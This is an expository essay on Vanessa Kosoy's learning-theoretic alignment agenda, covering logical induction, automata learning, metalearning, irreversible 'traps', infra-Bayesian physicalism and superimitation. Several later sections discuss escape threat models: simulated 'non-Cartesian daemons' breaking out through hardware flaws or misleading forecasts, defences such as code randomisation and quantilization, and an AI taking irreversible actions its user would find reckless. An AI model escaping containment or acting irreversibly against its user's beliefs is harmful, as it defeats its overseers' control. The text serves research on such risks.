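Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, does have theorems about uncertainty over mathematics. Imagined traders buy and sell shares in mathematical statements, and the prices serve as probabilities. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and a theorem prover proves more statements over time. The prices only have to prevent unlimited profits by traders whose strategies run in polynomial time and who risk a limited amount.

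Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable algorithm can set such prices, that the prices converge, and that in the limit they obey the laws of probability. If a polynomial-time program can list an endless series of theorems, the price of each theorem when the program lists it approaches $1 as the series continues, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

Kosoy accepts these results but thinks they leave out most of what an agent needs. Her first complaint is that they concern only beliefs. In the bet on a program's output, a logical inductor might put the chance of a 1 at one half, but the theory doesn't determine whether the agent should pay 0.1 to find out. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, approach this gap from theories of rational choice. They object that the dominant ones assume an agent can perform every relevant computation.

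Kosoy also complains that the guarantees hold only in the limit, with no useful rate of convergence. The algorithm learns from theorems in a fixed order, which she considers "bound to be astronomically inefficient", whereas a metacognitive agent should choose which programs to run. Her remaining complaints are that the theory does not address how much computation is used, and that a logical inductor does not use what it has learned to improve how it learns.

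Kosoy's criticisms of logical induction are fair, but her own model does not yet do much better on most of them. Its definition of regret ties beliefs to reward, which answers the first criticism. It still has no proven rates or efficient algorithm, and self-improvement exists only as a definition.

The two theories may also be complementary. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm forms its beliefs by imitating a prediction market in which hypotheses bet against each other, much as a logical inductor does. It then chooses actions that either yield high reward or help to tell the hypotheses apart. Appel and Kosoy think a fuller treatment of uncertainty about mathematics will still need metacognition.

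### Learning automata by asking questions

Kosoy's most concrete proposal for an efficient algorithm is to learn automata by running them on chosen inputs and receiving counterexamples to wrong guesses. Suppose an unknown program reads a string of zeros and ones and answers "yes" if the number of ones is divisible by three. The smallest automaton that does this has three states.

The learner tries a few short strings and gets "yes" for the empty string and 0, and "no" for 1, 10 and 11. Two states are enough to explain these outputs, so it guesses that the program outputs "yes" until it reads a 1 and "no" from then on. It therefore predicts "no" for 111, but the program outputs "yes". This counterexample shows that the learner was wrong to treat 1 and 11 as leading to the same state, because adding another 1 gives "no" after 1 and "yes" after 11. Adding a third state makes the guess correct.

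In the standard algorithms, every counterexample reveals at least one state that the learner had missed, so the learner needs fewer than n counterexamples for an automaton with n states. This bound and the polynomial limit on the number of runs have both been proved. If nobody supplies counterexamples and the agent cares about programs drawn from a known distribution, it can sample programs from that distribution, run them, and check its guess against the results. A guess that passes enough of these tests is probably right about most programs drawn from the distribution.

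To use this for planning, the agent would treat its prior over worlds as a program it can sample from. It would learn an automaton that captures some regularities of that program, then find the best policy according to the automaton. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* assumes that the automaton makes optimal planning feasible, and that a policy which earns less under the true prior than the automaton predicts will lead the agent to a counterexample. Both assumptions are strong. If the automaton predicts a reward of 80 and simulations give 60, the agent knows that the automaton is wrong somewhere, but it still has to find a particular program whose output the automaton gets wrong. Kosoy has not described a class of hypotheses for which both assumptions hold.

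Another problem is that the number of queries depends on the number of states. An automaton that keeps track of twenty independent switches has more than a million states, although one sentence can describe it. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend on the length of the description instead. She suggests using string machines, a framework for building automata out of diagrams of boxes joined by wires. Unrestricted string machines can represent any Turing machine, so they need limits to keep them tractable. How much they can express under various limits is an open question, as is the number of queries it takes to learn one.

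### Learning how to learn

An agent could also use what it has learned about programs to decide where to look next. If every regularity it has found so far was a small automaton, it might do well to search the small automata first. Kosoy calls this ability recursive metalearning. She presented the idea in a talk in 2023 and wrote a formal definition later.

In the definition, every hypothesis about programs comes with a prior over sharper versions of itself. Some program must compute this prior, so the agent can have beliefs about the prior too. The agent can then entertain a "metahypothesis" that this program computes the right prior, even if the agent hasn't worked out what that prior is.

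Such an assertion is circular, because it is a belief about the true table of outputs, and what the program computes depends on that same table. To give the assertion a definite meaning, Kosoy looks for self-consistent beliefs. In a simplified example, a slow program outputs the probability that some bit is 1, and the agent thinks the program is equally likely to output 0.9 or 0.3. If the agent believes that the program is right whatever it outputs, the agent's own probability that the bit is 1 should be 0.6. A belief that is consistent in this way is a fixed point. Kosoy uses Kakutani's theorem, which guarantees a fixed point for suitable functions that assign a convex set to every point of a convex set. She argues that the fixed points in her construction form a credal set, so the assertion becomes a hypothesis like any other.

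An agent is recursively metalearning if it satisfies a good enough regret bound for its class of hypotheses, with more regret allowed for more complex hypotheses, and if the class also contains each hypothesis's corresponding metahypothesis, which must not be much more complex than the hypothesis itself. If such an agent can learn a true hypothesis, it can also learn, with modest additional regret, to use the associated prior in its later learning, provided that prior is good.

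This would resolve the last of Kosoy's complaints about logical induction. A theorem implies that fixed points exist, but she has not shown that any agent, let alone an efficient one, satisfies both conditions.

### Whether the structure of mathematics runs out

Recursive metalearning remains useful for longer if there is always more structure to find. Kosoy conjectures that there is, but the conjecture remains unproved, and she needed three attempts to state it. She calls a hypothesis about programs true if its credal set contains a distribution from which the real table of outputs looks like a random draw to an observer with limited computing power.

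Kosoy's first version was that every true hypothesis can be sharpened into another true hypothesis with at least one more bit of information. This is correct, because no computable hypothesis describes every output, but uninteresting, because one can always sharpen a hypothesis by memorising a single fact, such as the output of one more program.

The second version required infinitely many more bits. This condition would be meaningful for an ordinary sequence. Suppose the nth bit depends only on how many times 2 divides n. All the odd positions share one bit, positions 2, 6, 10 and so on share another, and positions 4, 12, 20 and so on share a third. Each of these regularities covers infinitely many positions, and a finite automaton can express it. If the shared bits follow no computable rule, no automaton can express all the regularities together.

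With programs, however, a single memorised fact can produce infinitely many bits. Kosoy's example is all programs of the form "if 2+2=4 then output 0, otherwise" followed by some other instruction. An agent that can already evaluate such conditions needs only the fact that 2+2=4 to know that all these programs output 0.

The third version, the current form of the conjecture, therefore discounts whatever follows from memorised facts. Conditioning a true hypothesis Θ on finitely many observations must never yield the sharper hypothesis or one that is even sharper. For credal sets, Kosoy allows two kinds of conditioning. One discards the distributions that give the observation a probability below a chosen threshold, and the other updates every distribution on the observation, provided none gives it probability zero. The family of programs about 2+2 no longer counts as new structure, because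 Θ can include the rule for evaluating conditions, and a single observation then supplies the rest.

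## Irreversible actions and the side effects of computation

### Why traps defeat ordinary learning

Regret bounds normally assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* uses a small example to show what goes wrong otherwise. An agent must choose between two actions, A and B, each of which leads to a state it can never leave. In one environment A leads to the good state and B to the bad one, and in the other the outcomes are reversed.

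Suppose the good state gives a reward of 1 at every step and the bad state gives 0. An agent that chooses A with probability p loses 1 − p per step on average in the first environment and p per step in the second. These losses add up to 1, so in at least one environment the agent loses an average of at least 1/2 per step, forever. A smarter agent can't avoid this, because the only informative evidence comes after the choice.

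Other agents are a common source of traps because they have memories. A trader who cheats a customer cannot return to a time before the customer knew. If the trader could erase the customer's memory, the situation would be reversible, but Kosoy notes that this would break conventional learning theory in other ways.

An agent facing traps can still try to maximise its expected reward under its prior. If A is good with probability 0.9, it should take A. But the best plan is usually very hard to find. In small worlds without traps, efficient algorithms can learn by trial which hypothesis is true. With traps, the agent has to decide beforehand which experiments are worth the risk, and the answer depends on all its hypotheses at once. Even approximating the best plan is then NP-hard, including when the prior contains only a few deterministic hypotheses, each with few states.

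*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists other ways to attack the problem. Researchers could look for the best approximation possible in polynomial time, as they have for other NP-hard problems. Or the agent could begin with actions that its designer knows to be safe, and use what it learns from them to identify other safe actions. Kosoy calls this the "expanding safety envelope". Its main limitation is that an agent with a rich prior can establish only approximately that a new action is safe.

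### Learning from simulated disasters

An agent can repeatedly simulate events that it couldn't undo in the world, such as a shipwreck. Kosoy thinks it is reasonable, as an approximation, to assume that running most programs has no irreversible harmful side effects. Under this assumption, an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computation by experiment, including which plan is best under a given prior. If the agent's beliefs about the world take the form of a quoted prior, learning about programs therefore brings its behaviour closer to the best plan under that prior.

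This helps with the calculation but doesn't supply the missing evidence. Even with unlimited computing power, an agent would not know whether A or B was the good action. It could only work out the best choice given its prior, so in a world with traps a great deal depends on having a good prior.

Kosoy later sketched a simplified model of how such an agent could work. The sketch uses the problem numbers from *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, so she wrote it after April 2023. She probably wrote it before the end of 2024, when she listed several short notes on metacognitive agents among the programme's new developments.

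The agent in the sketch has a prior ζ over environments. Because of traps, it cannot learn which environment is the true one, but it can efficiently compute ζ(h), the probabilities of what it will observe after any history h. If the prior is over a small set of Markov decision processes, for example, the agent updates the probability of each by Bayes' rule and averages their predictions. Planning is still hard because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

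The agent treats each ζ(h) as a program that it can run and have beliefs about. Kosoy calls a hypothesis about these programs a metahypothesis, using the word more broadly than in her definition of recursive metalearning. She suggests small "infra-RDPs" as metahypotheses. An RDP, or regular decision process, is a world where a finite-state machine can extract from the history everything that matters for the next observation. The infra-Bayesian version uses credal sets instead of exact probabilities, so it can describe ζ coarsely without specifying the details.

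Suppose a pilot has to bring a ship into an unfamiliar harbour with twenty old charts, one of which is correct. Finding the best route is the intractable problem, because the route has to allow for everything the pilot might discover along the way. But staying in water deeper than ten metres might avoid the rocks on all twenty charts. If so, the pilot can discover this rule by simulating voyages on the charts, and the rule is simple enough for a small machine to apply.

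Kosoy divides the work between two algorithms. The metalearning algorithm searches for a good metahypothesis, using ζ as a simulator. It can examine any history, including ones that end in a trap, so it doesn't have to weigh the value of exploring against the danger. The metacontrol algorithm chooses the agent's real actions, using the metahypothesis in place of ζ. It must balance exploration and exploitation, because a metahypothesis may be a mixture of possibilities that only observation can tell apart. In one of Kosoy's examples, a finite-state machine marks certain actions as safe, meaning that they cause no long-term loss under any possibility in the mixture. The metacontrol algorithm can then explore with those actions as freely as an ordinary learner explores a world without traps.

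In the simplest version, all the metalearning happens before the agent acts. More realistically, the two algorithms run in parallel, and the agent applies metalearning to its current beliefs about the world instead of the original prior. Suppose depth measurements rule out all but three of the twenty charts, and a shallow northern channel is free of rocks on those three. The pilot had no reason to trust the channel while all twenty charts were possible, but now learns from new simulations that it is safe.

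Kosoy calls the guarantees such an agent would satisfy "opportunistic", meaning that the agent can exploit a useful metahypothesis whenever its current beliefs admit one. In her view, this addresses the difficulty of both planning and learning, because the agent plans with a coarser, easier model and learns about the physical world whenever that is easy.

An opportunistic guarantee is worth little, however, if there is no simple rule to exploit. That might be the case if the rocks on each chart were placed at random, and the agent would then face the intractable problem again. Kosoy also has no theorem here. She says an efficient metalearning algorithm "probably" exists for small infra-RDPs that satisfy appropriate assumptions, but she does not state the assumptions.

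### Programs that do harm

All of this assumes that simulated shipwrecks are harmless. Kosoy acknowledges that running some programs may cause harm. Computers are physical objects, and a program could exploit a hardware flaw to affect things outside the part of the machine it is supposed to use.

A program could also contain an intelligent agent. *Embedded Agency (full-text version)* describes an earlier form of this worry, in which an agent called Emmy might start other optimisers as subroutines, on purpose or by accident. These optimisers are dangerous if they are powerful and have different goals from hers. Emmy therefore has to reason without creating intelligent subsystems, or keep them weak, contained or aligned.

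A metacognitive agent seems especially exposed to this danger because it may simulate whole possible worlds, some of which have intelligent inhabitants. Kosoy calls a malign simulated agent that escapes from the computer a "non-Cartesian daemon". In a Cartesian model, the agent and the world affect each other only through the agent's actions and observations, so the model doesn't include the route by which the daemon escapes.

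*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* treats this as a case of an AI having the wrong beliefs. Kosoy counts an AI as aligned if it maximises the expected value of its user's utility function according to the user's beliefs, updated on any further evidence the AI has. An AI that is certain that running programs never has side effects could share the user's goals exactly and still fail this test. It could never learn from evidence that a simulation was dangerous, because it started by giving that possibility zero probability.

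As a remedy, Kosoy suggests randomising the code somewhat each time the agent runs a program. She doesn't explain how this would work, but presumably an exploit depends on the exact instructions. If there are a million ways of writing a program and ten of them trigger a flaw in the hardware, a random choice triggers it once in 100,000 runs on average.

She thinks this might be related to quantilization, Taylor's proposal that an agent should choose at random from, say, the best 1% of its options instead of always taking the best one. A harmful option is then at most a hundred times more likely than under a completely random choice. In the example, the agent could choose from the fastest 1% of the million versions and still trigger the flaw at most once in a thousand runs. Quantilization is attractive because nobody has to know which versions are harmful.

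Randomising the code might stop a daemon from exploiting the hardware, but it would not stop one that works through the program's output. If a simulated agent can make a simulation return a misleading forecast, every correct version of the code will return the same forecast. Kosoy suggests randomising the code in a footnote, and says only that it "should be possible" to obtain guarantees this way. She also concedes that shaping an AI's prior to deal with traps and side effects might make the AI less capable, though she can't yet tell by how much.

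### Putting the agent inside the world

A more thorough response is to model the agent and its computer as part of the world. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) develops a theory that does this. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy told Filan that Turing reinforcement learning was "the starting point for physicalism".

The main motivation for Turing reinforcement learning was a problem with Cartesian agents, rather than side effects. A Cartesian agent's hypotheses have to predict its own observations, so the laws of physics alone are not a complete hypothesis. The agent also needs "bridge rules", which translate particles and fields into observations such as the pixels of its camera. These rules are complicated, and they distort which hypotheses the agent considers simple. For example, if someone throws a towel over the camera, all the pixels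 turn black. To a Cartesian agent, the hypothesis that physics changes whenever this happens is only slightly more complex than the hypothesis that physics stays the same. A physicist would find it absurd, because a camera has no special place in the laws of nature.

A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the outputs of programs and the state of the physical universe. Kosoy and Appel replace bridge rules with the bridge transform, a mathematical operation that takes such a belief and works out which programs the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a program if the physical world would look different depending on the program's output.

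Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and with probability 0.2 if it is 0. If the two probabilities were equal, the lamp would not depend on the output, and there would be no reason to think that the universe was running the program. If they were 1 and 0, the universe would certainly be running it. With 0.9 and 0.2, the two distributions overlap by 0.3 (0.2 for "lit" plus 0.1 for "unlit"). Kosoy and Appel proved that the probability that the universe is not running the program is at most this overlap. It could be lower, because a more detailed description of the world might reveal other traces of the output.

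For this to work, the agent must be uncertain about the output and must represent that uncertainty in the infra-Bayesian way, as a set of probability distributions. Kosoy says that with ordinary probability distributions, the bridge transform degenerates and more or less every program counts as running.

The agent finds itself in the world by applying the same test to its own source code. Kosoy gave Filan the example of an agent that might see a red room and then raise its left or right hand. Suppose that, under some hypothesis, the physical world would differ depending on which hand the agent's program outputs when its input is a red room. Then the universe is running that program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room.

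Running a program on the agent's computer is now an event in the world like any other. An agent that simulates itself should therefore expect to have the experiences of the simulated copy. The original model has no counterpart to this. Kosoy and Appel proved that if the computer runs only programs that don't involve the agent, and its expected reports fit the agent's beliefs about programs, a policy gets the same score as it would in a Cartesian model with a computer attached. They also proved many other properties of the bridge transform, but no regret bounds.

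Under the original theory's awkward "monotonicity principle", the agent could never prefer that a program not run, because a closer look at the world might always reveal another running program. A selfish agent had to consider its own death the worst possible outcome, and no agent could object to a simulation because someone suffers in it. By the end of 2024, Kosoy had proposed a way to remove the principle, and an article on the non-monotonic version followed in April 2025. Its weaker conditions require, roughly, that the universe runs logically equivalent programs together, and that it runs any program whose output determines whether another program runs. An agent can still learn that a program is running but can't confidently learn that one is not.

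Kosoy has renamed the theory "formal computational realism", apparently in 2025 or later, as she was still using the old name at the end of 2024. She says it can be seen as a rejection of physicalism, because it holds that a physical theory has no meaning without beliefs about computation.

### Thinking first and acting afterwards

Kosoy used the physicalist theory to define more exactly what an agent could learn in a world with traps. She wrote this definition after she had dropped monotonicity, because it uses the replacement conditions, and before she renamed the theory. The agent has three parts:

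- The Simulator is a computer that runs whatever programs the Learner sends it and reports the results. Kosoy compares these runs to thought experiments.
- The Learner is the learning algorithm. It chooses which programs to run and finally writes a program for the Controller.
- The Controller is a computer connected to the outside world. It runs the Learner's program, which takes in observations and chooses actions.

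The agent operates in two phases. During training, the Learner experiments on the Simulator and receives no observations from outside. During deployment, the Controller runs the finished program. This resembles the simplest version of the two-level sketch, where the pilot runs all the simulations before setting sail.

The Learner has a fixed prior about the physical universe and learns about computable mathematics, which helps it work out which plans are best under that prior. It does not try to find out which hypothesis about the physical universe is true, because traps make that impossible in general. Kosoy's criterion compares agents with different amounts of training. For each training time up to some limit N, it measures the agent's regret against the best alternative policy at that point, and the average regret must shrink towards zero as N grows. Because the criterion considers each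 training time separately, the agent doesn't have to account for traps within its own thinking.

The Learner has to choose some of its experiments at random. If it tested a plan on a predictable set of simulated cases, its hypotheses would allow for a Murphy who behaves well in exactly those cases and badly in all others. Murphy cannot predict which cases a random sample will include, so he cannot plan to behave well only in those.

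The criterion deliberately ignores the side effects of the Simulator's programs, whether physical, such as a daemon's escape, or what Kosoy calls "mindcrime", where running a program is bad in itself according to the agent's values. Her main reason is that the agent needs to experiment without limit to learn, and it usually could not do so if the criterion counted side effects. The criterion also assumes that the Simulator reports its results correctly and that the Controller runs the program it receives.

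Kosoy recognises that this departs from judging a policy by all of its consequences as seen from the prior. She defends it with a principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on decision theory, that a fair problem depends only on what an agent decides and not on how it reaches the decision. Rational agents would do badly on a test that rewarded irrational reasoning, but Yudkowsky argued that such a test is unfair. Kosoy counts the side effects of simulations as part of how the agent decides.

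This is a reasonable way to decide which agents have reasoned well, but it doesn't affect whether a daemon escapes. Kosoy addresses that danger separately. During training, the agent receives no observations from outside, which "arguably makes it unlikely" that anything inside could learn to mount a cyberattack. During deployment, any danger comes from the program the Controller is running, and the criterion accounts for that program's effects. The designers could also give the agent a way to modify itself to be safer, though Kosoy thinks this would probably require shaping the prior carefully.

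The argument about training is the most persuasive of these, but a prior that is useful for planning has to contain a lot of information about what the physical world may be like, and that might include how computers work. The argument also doesn't cover a metacognitive agent that keeps running programs while it acts in the world, since such an agent can feed outside observations into its simulations.

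### Faster thinking as an advantage

Kosoy's alignment proposal, computational superimitation, also builds on the idea of an agent with a computer. She devised the proposal in 2022 as "PreDCA" and later called it "physicalist superimitation". The AI would use the bridge transform to find which agents the universe is running and identify its user among them. It would then infer the user's goals from the user's policy and pursue those goals more effectively than the user can. The proposal is still informal.

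An AI can infer a user's goals perfectly from the user's policy only in the limit where the user already pursues them perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. If the user is less than perfect, the AI's mistakes about the goals may cancel out what it gains by planning better. The AI therefore needs some definite advantage over the user. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* considers giving it more ways to observe and act, but Kosoy finds this disappointing because she wants the AI to have greater "cognitive power" as well.

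Kosoy's preferred solution treats both the user and the AI as metacognitive agents and gives the AI a faster computer. Both can then start from the same beliefs and goals, and the AI does better because it runs programs sooner, or runs some that the user could never run. For the mathematical analysis, she expects to study the limit in which both can run every program, with the AI approaching that limit faster.

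Traps make it important that the AI and the user share starting beliefs. If every mistake were reversible, an AI whose prior differed somewhat from the user's would eventually learn the same things. With traps, it might take an irreversible action that seemed sensible under its own prior but reckless under the user's. Kosoy thinks the difference may not be critical, but says the AI might have to rely more on the prior it infers from the user.
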